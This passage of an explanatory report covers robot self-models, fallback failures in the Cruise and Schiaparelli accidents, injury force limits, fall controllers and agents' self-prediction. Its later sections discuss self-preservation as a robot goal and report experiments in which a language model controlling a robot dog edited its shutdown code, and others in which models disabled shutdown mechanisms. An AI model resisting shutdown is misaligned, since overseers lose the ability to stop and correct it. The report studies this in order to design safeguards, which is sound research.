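Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software's response depended on the type of collision. After many collisions the taxi pulled out of traffic, and after others it stayed where it was. Pulling over is a sensible way to avoid a second crash unless a person is under the taxi. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the software had also misjudged the locations of the pedestrian and the taxi.

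The taxi's sensors picked up signs that something was wrong. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify or track them. The wheel slip finally triggered the stop, without which the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A damaged robot can use the same kind of signal. The software could stop the taxi without identifying the cause, but the taxi took five seconds to come to rest after the first wheel spin.

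Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed permission from a remote operator before moving again. The operators connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the taxi was already moving. If it had waited for them, it probably would not have dragged her.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said a taxi with the new version would have stayed still in the same situation. The company had needed about three weeks to search its driving data and run simulations, partly because the circumstances were so rare. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025. By then, as NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) notes, Cruise had ceased business operations.

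### A Mars lander that calculated a negative altitude

The European Space Agency lost its Schiaparelli lander on October 19, 2016, because the lander's computer calculated that the lander was below ground. The official inquiry traced the error to the moment the parachute opened, according to its chairman's summary, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017).

The lander swung so hard under the parachute that its rotation briefly exceeded the maximum its sensor could measure. The sensor set a warning flag, and while the flag was set, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth.

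If the software assumed a steady turn of 100 degrees per second, for instance, it would add 100 degrees to the estimated angle in one second, while the lander's real swings would largely cancel out. The engineers believed the flag stayed up for only 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. The software's estimate of the lander's orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

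The radar then correctly measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. To convert this to an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt:

altitude = radar distance × cos(tilt)

With almost no tilt, a distance of 4 km gives an altitude of about 4 km. With a tilt of 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so the same distance gives an altitude of about −3.9 km. The software didn't check whether that altitude was possible.

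The lander detected that the radar disagreed with its other estimates. Its designers had considered only a radar fault, and it couldn't land without the radar, so after five seconds it accepted the reading anyway. It never checked whether its estimated orientation was wrong. The radar echoes showed that the lander wasn't upside down, because the radar could receive echoes from the ground only if it was pointing downwards.

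Because the calculated altitude was below the threshold for the final descent, the lander released its parachute and fired its thrusters. It switched them off after 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. It was still about 3.7 km up, and it hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

A wrong model also contributed to the accident. The engineers had simulated the landing many times with varied settings, but their parachute model left out the canopy's pulsing. The inquiry found that this pulsing alone could explain the violent swinging. All the simulated landings shared this gap, like the models in an ensemble trained on the same data. Tolker-Nielsen notes that NASA's experience should have led the engineers to expect such motion. If the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and nobody would have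 found the other weaknesses.

### Choosing a protective action under doubt

Pulling over would have been reasonable after a side impact, and switching off the thrusters would have been right on the ground. A fallback policy can therefore be safe in the situation the robot has inferred but disastrous in its actual situation. Safety proofs for such policies usually assume that the robot knows its current state, so they don't cover this kind of mistake.

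One solution is to compare the possible actions in every plausible situation, as pessimistic planners do with plausible models. Suppose a taxi's software estimates a 98% chance that a collision was a side impact and a 2% chance that somebody is under the car. Suppose also that waiting in the lane has a harm of 1, pulling over after a side impact has a harm of 0, and dragging a person has a harm of 500. The expected harm from pulling over is 0.02 × 500 = 10, so the taxi should wait. Pulling over is better only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 in 500.

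This calculation helps only if the software assigns a realistic probability to somebody being under the car. The taxi's designers could also have written a simpler rule that, after hitting a person, the car doesn't move until someone has checked. A lander can't wait like this, but its software can require stronger evidence for actions that it can't undo, such as releasing the parachute.

The inquiry also recommended checking for physically impossible estimates. An altitude can't be negative, and it can't drop from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. A robot arm could use similar rules. Its hand can't be further from its shoulder than the length of the arm and any tool it is holding, and a joint can't turn faster than its motor allows. These checks take little computation and don't depend on a learned model, but they catch only large errors. If an error of 200 m had passed these checks and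 the lander had switched off its thrusters that far above the ground, it would still have crashed at nearly 140 km/h.

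## How should damage to the robot be weighed against harm to people?

Engineers should leave harm to people out of the robot's damage score and give it a separate limit or a higher priority. A self-model can predict that one movement will snap the robot's arm and another will hit a bystander, but it can't determine which is worse. International standards for factory arms settle much of that question by limiting how hard a robot may press or strike each part of a person's body. The standards for humanoids, which can fall on people, are unfinished, and the controllers that soften falls are designed to protect the robot.

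### How a single score can sacrifice a person

Suppose a humanoid robot is falling next to someone sitting on the floor. It can brace with its arm, or twist to spare the arm and land partly on the person. Its engineers rate damage to the robot and injury to the person on one scale, and the robot picks the action with the lowest total harm.

| Action | Damage to the robot | Harm to the person | Total |
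|---|---|---|---|
| Brace with the arm | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Twist to spare the arm | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The robot twists, even though its self-model predicted both outcomes correctly. Counting harm to people double would make it brace instead, because the totals would be 10 for bracing and 13 for twisting. But if the company later fits a more expensive hand and the damage from bracing rises from 8 to 20, the total for bracing becomes 22 and the robot twists again. With any fixed weight, a sufficiently expensive part can still lead the robot to choose the action that does more harm to the person.

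A separate limit on harm to people avoids this problem. If harm to a person may not exceed 2, the robot can't twist, whatever its arm costs. This works like the harm budgets used in safe exploration, except that harm to people has its own budget. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar structure for robots that update themselves. Their formula weighs task performance against penalties for changing too fast and losing old skills, but treats safety as a separate condition that the robot must always meet.

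It seems best to combine a limit on harm to people with a strict order of priorities. Among the actions that stay within the limit, the robot picks the one that damages itself least. If every action exceeds the limit, which can easily happen during a fall, it picks the one that harms people least. A limit alone would give no guidance in that situation. A strict order alone would make the robot wreck its arm to avoid brushing someone's sleeve, because it would consider its own damage only when choosing between actions that harm people equally.

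### How hard may a robot hit someone?

The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes the specification's requirements. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page by DGUV, the German accident insurers whose institute helped develop the limits, they are based on either the point at which pressure becomes painful or the onset of injury, such as swelling or a small bruise.

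The force limits depend on the body part. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list 65 newtons (N) for the face, 130 N for the skull, 140 N for the hand and 210 N for the back. (One newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram object.) These limits apply when the robot traps or keeps pressing on a body part. For a brief knock, the limits for the hand and back double to 280 N and 420 N. The consultancy IBF Solutions says the revised standard also limits pressure, which matters most for sharp edges because they concentrate even a modest force on a small area.

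A robot can't measure the force of a blow before it lands, so the specification provides a way to predict it. It treats the body part as a mass on a spring. If all the energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring, the peak force is

F = v √(μk)

Here v is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the two masses:

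1/μ = 1/(mass of the body part) + 1/(effective mass of the robot)

The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of whatever it is carrying. To stay within a force limit F_max, the robot must keep its speed below F_max / √(μk).

Suppose an arm has 20 kg of moving parts and might bump into someone's back, for which the specification assumes a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 35 N per millimetre. With an empty hand, the arm's effective mass is 10 kg, the reduced mass μ is 8 kg, and the arm may move at up to 0.79 m/s. If it picks up a 5 kg part, the permitted speed drops to 0.68 m/s. If the robot's self-model leaves out the part, it will keep moving at 0.79 m/s and could hit the person with about 490 N instead of 420 N.

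Even this simple calculation needs information that robot makers often don't provide. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, tested four commercial arms and found reliable joint masses from the manufacturer for only one. They then drove the arms into a device that imitates a trapped hand or back, at speeds calculated to stay within the limits. One arm should have hit the hand with 280 N but reached 427 N. Another reached 413 N, even though they had calculated its effective mass from a full model of its dynamics. For the back, the formula usually overestimated the force, which would slow the robot unnecessarily.

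This was a harsh test of the formula, which assumes that the body part can recoil. But Kirschner and colleagues show that the specification's definitions are so inconsistent that engineers could apply the formula to brief blows to a trapped hand. The force also depends on how soon the robot senses the contact and how quickly it brakes. An accurate self-model therefore has to include the robot's reactions as well as its mass, and engineers still need to measure the resulting force. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that these measurements take about five hours for three contact points and two body parts.

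### What the standards leave out

The 2025 standard from ISO, the international standards body, is of limited use for a humanoid in a home or a shop because it excludes consumer robots and service robots that the public can approach (ISO, 2025). Even in factories, it doesn't cover the hazards that arise when a mobile platform moves a robot arm around the site.

ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for robots that must actively balance, was still a committee draft in June 2026. It covers only workplaces that restrict public access, and ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into a workplace. A revised standard for service robots, ISO 13482, was then awaiting final approval, and ISO lists physical contact with people among the subjects it covers. The contact limits may change too. Work on a new document about injury thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*,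 a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

According to The Robot Report, an IEEE study group has asked for standard ways to measure a humanoid's stability and its behaviour during a fall. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and also concluded that standards lag behind the technology.

Falls matter because they easily exceed the limits for arms. If a robot 1.3 metres tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the ground at about 6 m/s. For a 35 kg robot, the formula above permits about 0.64 m/s against a person's back. The formula isn't meant for such violent impacts, but the gap is so large that the fall would almost certainly be dangerous to someone lying where the head lands.

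### Learning to fall without breaking

In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to protect itself once it can no longer keep its balance. A small network checks the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements 50 times a second. When this network predicts an unavoidable fall, on average about 0.4 seconds before impact, a second network takes over from the walking controller.

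The second network learned in simulation through reinforcement learning that penalized contact force, joint strain and overloaded motors. The contact penalty multiplies the force on each part that hits the ground by a weight based on how expensive and important that part is. The weight is 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. The robot learned to brace with its elbows while flipping its hands upwards, and sometimes to turn its waist by 180 degrees, which no person could do.

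The team compared this controller with three alternatives in more than 5,000 simulated falls:

| Response to the fall | Average peak contact force | Average peak joint torque | Contacts with protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking controller | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose with arms and legs close to the body | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Let the joints give way with some resistance | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
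| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

Meng and colleagues highlight that contact force in simulation was 68% lower than with the walking controller. Letting the joints give way is a fairer comparison because it is easy to do in a fall, and the force was 59% lower than with that method. On the physical robot, they measured peak impulse, which is force added up over a tenth of a second. It fell by 22%, from 367 to 286 newton-seconds. This improvement is useful but doesn't confirm the much larger force reductions in simulation.

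Other projects reach similar conclusions about active falling. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a humanoid that went limp had higher accelerations and joint forces than one that responded actively. The robot in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned to form a triangle with its arms and spread its legs to lower its body. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines padding with a controller that turns the robot so the padded parts land first.

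### Do these controllers consider bystanders?

SafeFall does not weigh damage to the robot against harm to people. Its penalties include no term for a person, and it receives no camera images, so it can't distinguish an empty floor from one where a child is playing. The robot also covers more ground when it falls with its arms braced and legs spread, which could bring a bystander within reach.

Adding a camera without changing the penalties could make the robot more dangerous to people. A person is softer than concrete, so landing on one would reduce the contact force on the robot. If the simulation included people as ordinary soft objects, a controller trained only to minimize damage to the robot might learn to land on them. A limit on harm to people would have to be in place before the camera was added.

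False alarms also put bystanders at risk, because they make a robot drop to the ground when it could have stayed up. The predictor wrongly detected a fall in 0.06% of stable moments, which at 50 checks a second would be about 108 false detections an hour. The real rate is probably much lower, since the test recordings were full of pushes and slips, and the team saw no false alarms when they gently pushed the physical robot. But a rate that is acceptable in a laboratory may be too high for a crowded corridor.

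Some measures, such as padding, protect both the person and the robot by making a collision less stiff. By the formula above, a pad as stiff as a person's back would reduce the force of a blow there by about 29%. Even so, SafeFall's average peak force of 1,279 N is three times the limit for a brief blow to the back, although a person would absorb the impact differently than the ground would.

A robot should therefore try to stay out of positions where it could fall on someone. Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid called Digit 5 in September 2026 that, by the company's account, watches for people and avoids them, stops or sits down. This reaction protects the person, although Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come*, describes it as cowering. A robot that is already sitting has a much shorter distance to fall. The company hasn't shown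 how often the system misses someone, and a person it missed would have little chance to get clear if the robot fell. Even someone who reacted instantly would cover only about 60 cm at normal walking speed in the 0.4 seconds between SafeFall's warning and the impact.

### Artificial pain

A robot can also protect itself with reflexes that work like pain. Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin, then at Leibniz University Hannover, presented such a system in 2016. They put a fingertip sensor for pressure and temperature on a robot arm and used a model of human skin and nerves to convert the sensor's readings into light, moderate or severe pain.

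The reflex depends on how much damage the contact could cause. "Pain" here is a number that triggers a movement, and the robot doesn't need to feel anything. In light pain, the arm draws back smoothly until the contact ends and then returns to its task. In moderate pain, it draws back faster and further. In severe pain, it goes passive, because more movement could aggravate the damage.

Such a reflex can also help a person, because the robot and the person push on each other with equal force. An arm that draws back from a painful contact also releases a trapped hand. But a metal arm can survive far more than the 140 N allowed for that hand, so a threshold based on damage to the robot would trigger the reflex too late. The threshold has to be based on human limits when the robot is around people.

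An arm that jerks away from a hot pan could hit someone standing behind it, so the withdrawal needs a speed limit and a check for people in its path.

### Should a robot have a stake in its own survival?

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio went much further than reflexes, proposing that robots regulate their own internal condition, as animals regulate temperature and energy, and treat self-preservation as an overarching goal. Soft bodies full of sensors would make the robots vulnerable and let them sense how well they are doing. Man and Damasio argue that such a machine would have its own reasons to care about what it does, which might help it behave intelligently in situations nobody planned for.

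They recognized that this could be dangerous and suggested also giving the robots empathy, so that harm to others would count as bad for the robot itself. But if empathy is only one of several factors in the robot's overall condition, a large enough threat to the robot can outweigh it, as the expensive hand did in the table. To prevent this, empathy would have to set a limit on what the robot may do to protect itself, however large the threat.

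The larger worry is that a robot with survival as a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Avoiding damage doesn't by itself create that reason. Suppose a robot loses 2 points a minute for wear and scores 0 while it is off. If only wear counts, it scores higher when off. If it also gains 5 points a minute for its task, it scores a net 3 points a minute while on, so it has a reason to stay on. A reward for survival itself would have the same effect. The robot can act on that reason only if it can influence the shutdown and has learned or worked out how, which is unlikely for a walking controller that receives only joint readings.

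A robot trained to avoid damage would have a reason to avoid being switched off if that would damage it. A humanoid, for example, falls over when it suddenly loses power. Engineers can remove that reason by making the stop gentle. An earlier version of the humanoid Digit has an emergency stop that keeps its motors powered until it has come to rest without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This also protects people nearby. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues more generally that engineers should define in advance what state a robot must enter when it loses permission to act.

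### Tests of whether robots resist being stopped

The most direct test is in Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, in which a large language model controlled a robot dog. The model had to patrol a room and could see through the dog's camera. If a person pressed a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", the robot would switch off at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials, the model saw someone press the button and took steps to prevent the shutdown, for example by editing the code that handled it. Explicitly telling the model to allow the shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

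With only 10 physical trials, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The model may have resisted shutdown because it would have interrupted the patrol, so the experiment doesn't show that the model was acting to protect the dog's body. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* supports this simpler explanation. In more than 100,000 trials without a robot, several of 13 language models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. But the models differed greatly, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for 12 of them are better read as evidence against widespread resistance.

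None of these experiments tested whether training a robot to avoid damage makes it resist shutdown. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical robots, one with a penalty for damage and one without, and giving both a way to block their stop button. They would need to try both a gentle and an abrupt stop, because a robot that resists only the abrupt stop may just be avoiding a fall.

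In the meantime, engineers can make it harder for a robot to resist being shut down. The robot dog's model could avoid being stopped by editing its shutdown code, which a separate stop circuit would have prevented. A humanoid needs software to sit down safely, so the main controller shouldn't be able to interfere with that software, and a timer should cut the power if the robot hasn't come to rest. A robot with legs could still walk away from the person trying to press the button, so it also needs a wireless stop.

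## Can an agent learn what it can and cannot do?

An agent can learn, to some extent, what it can and cannot do. Robots and language-model agents can often rank tasks by how likely they are to fail at them, but language-model agents usually predict success rates that are much too high. Training on real results reduces this error, though engineers may have to repeat the training when the agent's tools or tasks change.

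### From a model of the body to a model of competence

A self-model can predict where a robot's hand will be, but whether the robot gets a mug onto a shelf also depends on its camera, its grip, its controller and the mug. A competence model predicts the combined effect of all these factors, as the probability that a given agent will succeed at a given task in a given setting.

An agent's average success rate is a poor guide to whether it can do a particular kind of task. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) tested general-purpose AI agents on robot tasks. Across the three strongest, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, 38% of attempts to transport objects succeeded, but only 11% of attempts to use tools did. An agent that relied on its overall average would take on too many tool tasks.

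*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that psychologists use the word metacognition for a loop of monitoring and control. A person or machine monitors its own progress or uncertainty, then uses the result to decide whether to carry on, check something, ask for help or stop. An estimate of competence is therefore useful only if it can change what the agent does next.

### When should an agent ask for help?

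Suppose a failure costs 10, asking for help costs 1, and help always prevents the failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p, acting alone costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than 1 only if p is above 90%. More generally, the agent should act alone only if

p > 1 − (cost of help / cost of failure)

If a failure costs 100, the threshold rises to 99%. If it costs only 2, the threshold drops to 50%.

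Under the original penalties, an agent that estimates its chance of success at 92% will act alone. If it actually succeeds 72% of the time, its average penalty is 2.8 per task, compared with 1 for asking. Too little confidence also raises the penalty. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time but estimates 85% will always ask, and its penalty will be 1 per task instead of the average of 0.2 for acting alone.

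Calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose the agent that succeeds 72% of the time learns to predict a 72% chance of success on every task. It's now perfectly calibrated on average, so it always asks and incurs a penalty of 1. But if half its tasks are easy, with a 98% success rate, and half are hard, with a 46% success rate, an agent that could tell them apart would act alone on the easy ones and ask about the hard ones. Its average penalty would drop to 0.6.

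Researchers often measure this second ability with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### A robot that stops when it is unsure

In November 2026, the Technical University of Munich announced a robot that stops and waits for help when it isn't sure what to do. Researchers then show it the movement and retrain it on the situations it was unsure about. In idw's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), Ralf Römer, who led the work with Angela Schoellig, says this reduces the training required by up to 20%.

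Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, describe how to measure the uncertainty. They use vision-language-action models and similar networks that start from random numbers and adjust them in small steps until they form a sequence of movements. The team fine-tunes two copies of a model on the same data in different orders. They then give both copies the same half-finished movement and compare the adjustments, v₁ and v₂, that each copy would make next:

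uncertainty = average of s/(1 − s) × |v₁ − v₂|²

Here s rises from 0, when the numbers are random, to 1, when the movement is finished. The weight s/(1 − s) is 1 at the halfway point and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement about a nearly finished movement counts most. This is again ensemble disagreement, but about what the robot should do rather than what its body will do.

The team set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, using only successful runs. They tested the alarm in two simulators and on a real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. Its balanced accuracy was 72%, compared with 64% for the best existing method and 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs in which the alarm did not go off. That second share was 81%, which implies that the alarm caught about 63% of failures.

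The help-or-act rule shows when such an alarm is worth having. Suppose that the alarm keeps these rates, that a stop always comes in time to prevent the failure, and that each stop carries a penalty of 1.

| Robot's success rate without help | Cost if it always acts alone | Cost if it always asks | Cost if it acts until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
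| 99% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The alarm is the best choice only if the robot succeeds in about 80% to 97% of its tasks. Below that range, the alarm misses too many failures, so the robot should ask every time. Above it, the disruption from false alarms outweighs the benefit of preventing failures.

The Munich robot hasn't reached that range on new tasks. In a separate experiment, the team used the uncertainty score to choose which demonstrations to collect for three real tasks, including stacking bowls and putting a Lego brick in a drawer. After 150 demonstrations, average success, counting partial credit, was 47%, compared with 39% for the next best selection method. Targeted retraining helps, but a robot at this level still needs close supervision.

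Retraining can also outdate a competence estimate, because a network that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones. *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this loss by freezing the original network and adding small modules called adapters, which increase its size by about 2% per task. The robot picks the adapter whose training data most resemble the current situation. An estimate for an old task should therefore stay valid for longer if the robot picks the right adapter.

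### Does unfamiliar mean likely to fail?

The Munich score measures how well the training data cover a situation, not the chance of success. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own single-model method, which measures how far the model's internal representation of a scene is from its representations of training scenes. The two methods ranked tasks about equally well, but the single-model score was up to 50 times faster to compute.

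Keller and colleagues also found that the usual test is easier than it looks. Some tasks had many training demonstrations and others had few, so a score could do well just by separating the tasks with more demonstrations from those with fewer. The test therefore shows little about whether a score can identify the difficult starting positions within one task. They stress that unfamiliarity doesn't imply failure. For example, a robot may succeed with a strange-looking mug and drop a familiar one.

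*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that uses the internal activity of a vision-language-action model during a task to estimate the likelihood of failure as a single number. The developers trained it on successful and failed runs, then tested it on tasks outside its training data, in simulation and on real robots. It gave the best trade-off between accuracy and early warning among the detectors they compared, which suggests that signs of failure are partly the same from one task to another. But Römer and colleagues point out that recording failures on real robots can be unsafe and expensive.

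Some newer signals don't require a second model. In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure how irregularly the model adjusts random numbers as it turns them into a movement. They used this measure to detect failing runs well before the runs ended.

It also matters when a robot asks for help, not just how often. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated robot that asks for help when a learned score indicates uncertainty. Its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower when it asked equally often but at random moments.

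### Giving a general model a body it can look up

A general vision-language model may be able to work out what to write on a sheet of paper but not where the robot must put its hand for the pen to touch the paper. Similarly, the humanoid study described earlier found that general models couldn't reliably match joint angles to a body. *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with KnowBody, software that connects a vision-language model to a robot and gives the model a partial self-model to use.

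KnowBody builds the self-model from one recorded movement that has nothing to do with the task, along with the robot's technical specifications and separate measurements. The vision-language model can then ask where the tip of a tool is, which way to move to shift something in the camera image, or whether the whole arm can follow a path. If the evidence doesn't cover a question, the answer is "unknown". To place a tool, the software calculates

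hand position = desired tip position − offset from hand to tip

If the pen tip is 12 cm below the hand, for instance, the hand has to stop 12 cm above the paper. The software stores this offset only until the robot changes its grip, but keeps the shape of the fingers in the permanent model. This would prevent the mistake in the earlier example of the arm and the tool.

The team tested four real-world tasks: placing a toy duck, pushing an apple, writing and pouring. In this small test of 32 trials, the robot completed 75% of tasks with KnowBody and 25% with the standard software, using the same vision-language model with the same weights. When KnowBody could also learn from one attempt to the next, the robot needed 29% to 53% fewer rounds of planning for its fifth success at a task than for its first.

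If a new measurement changes the self-model, KnowBody rechecks every lesson that depended on the old version. Suppose the robot has learned that pouring works when the bottle's neck is 3 cm above the cup, then discovers that its estimate of the neck's position was 2 cm too high. The recorded pours actually succeeded at a height of 1 cm, so the lesson has to change.

### Does the robot know how much it can lift?

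Before each movement, KnowBody runs a separate program that checks the joint limits, the edges of the workspace and collisions between parts of the arm, so it doesn't rely on the vision-language model to keep the arm within its limits. The program can reject a path that the self-model had approved earlier, and what the robot learns about its body can't loosen these checks.

Payload, the weight a robot can carry, is harder to check because it depends on the arm's pose. Suppose a shoulder motor can supply 20 newton-metres beyond what it needs to hold up the arm itself. Holding a 3 kg object 0.5 m from the shoulder takes about 15 newton-metres, but holding it at 0.8 m takes about 24. The arm can lift the object close to its body but not at full reach. A single payload limit would be too strict close to the body or too lax at full reach.

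A good result on a safety benchmark such as ASIMOV, which Wang and colleagues list in their survey, would show at most that a model can apply a limit it has read, not that the robot can judge what its own arm can lift. The robot also has to estimate the object's weight, which a camera may not show, as with the opaque bottle of rice. A more useful test would measure how often a robot, given boxes of unknown weight, refuses ones it could lift and attempts ones it couldn't. The robot could improve its guess by raising each box a centimetre and measuring the load on its motors.

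### Language-model agents predict their own success

In several experiments, researchers have asked language-model agents how likely they are to complete a task, then compared the answers with the results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 difficult software repairs as the tasks. A second copy of each model, which could read the code but not run or change it, estimated the chance that the first copy would fix the problem.

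In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success at command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. Each model then attempted every task 32 times. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, leaving 87.

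| Tasks | Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% |
| Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% |
| Software repairs | Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% |
| Command-line tasks | GLM-5.2 | about 86% | 73% |
| Command-line tasks | Tmax-9B | about 77% | 55% |
| Command-line tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | about 80% | 42% |
| Open geometry problems | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

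Every model was overconfident. GLM-5.2, by far the largest of the three command-line models, was the best calibrated. All three became slightly more overconfident on a harder set of tasks. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, whose calibration may differ.

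The geometry result probably exaggerates the general problem. ChatGPT searched for problems it rated above 50%, so its list would contain many overestimates even if its errors were random. A planner likewise tends to pick the actions its model overrates. Its ratings still helped rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. ChatGPT solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). Khaitan and colleagues found that it often mistook a plausible first step for a full proof.

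Overconfidence can cause bad decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding jobs, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every job would therefore earn about nothing on average, while a model that judged its own ability perfectly would earn about 50 cents per offer.

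The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and earned almost nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. It got no better at telling which jobs it could do, so it mainly learned to be more cautious. These are older models, but the experiment suggests that better estimates would lead to better decisions even if the models kept choosing in the same way.

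### Does confidence become more accurate during the task?

There is only weak evidence that an agent judges its chances of success better after it has started work. When Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of the model watch a repair in progress, the copy's confidence usually fell (in 97% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5), and it fell by about the same amount whether the repair later succeeded or failed. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, all the Claude Sonnet models became more confident and more overconfident as they worked.

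Seeing finished work can also be misleading. Before one of the repairs, the reviewing model estimated a 45% chance of success because it had identified a specific risk. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading the finished code, which looked sensible, but the repair failed.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' stated confidence with a predictor that used only the number of steps taken so far. The agents' estimates weren't consistently better. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

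Lin and colleagues explain why an agent can't work out its chance of finishing a task just by combining its confidence in each step, even if that confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent completes the task in about 60% of its attempts. If the errors always happen together, it completes the task in 95% of attempts, and if they never happen in the same attempt, it does so in only 50%.

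### Correcting the numbers and training on results

The simplest remedy is to adjust an agent's stated confidence to match its past results. If an agent succeeded in 72% of the tasks for which it stated 92% confidence, software can replace 92% with 72%. Kaddour and colleagues tried a version of this on the reviews by GPT-5.2-Codex. It reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 0.42 to 0.01.

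This corrects the probabilities but doesn't improve the ranking. The AUROC of these reviews was only 0.58, so most corrected estimates would presumably be close to the model's overall success rate of 35%. Under the help-or-act rule above, the agent would ask for help with nearly every repair. That would be the right decision, but the agent still couldn't tell which repairs it could do alone.

The correction also applies only to tasks like those in the record. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that a world model's confidence or disagreement score doesn't guarantee a limit on error until someone has calibrated it for the kind of request being made.

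Training can improve the ranking as well. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a small language model carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation and stated its confidence at every step. After each attempt, it received a reward that included the term

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose the model succeeds at a certain task 30% of the time. If it claims 90%, this term averages 0.43. If it claims 30%, the term averages 0.79, which is the highest possible value, so the most profitable answer is the accurate one.

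Training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the model worse at its tasks. The ranking in the first few steps also improved, but only by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its predictions are therefore good enough for deciding whether to start a task, but not for noticing that a promising attempt is going wrong.

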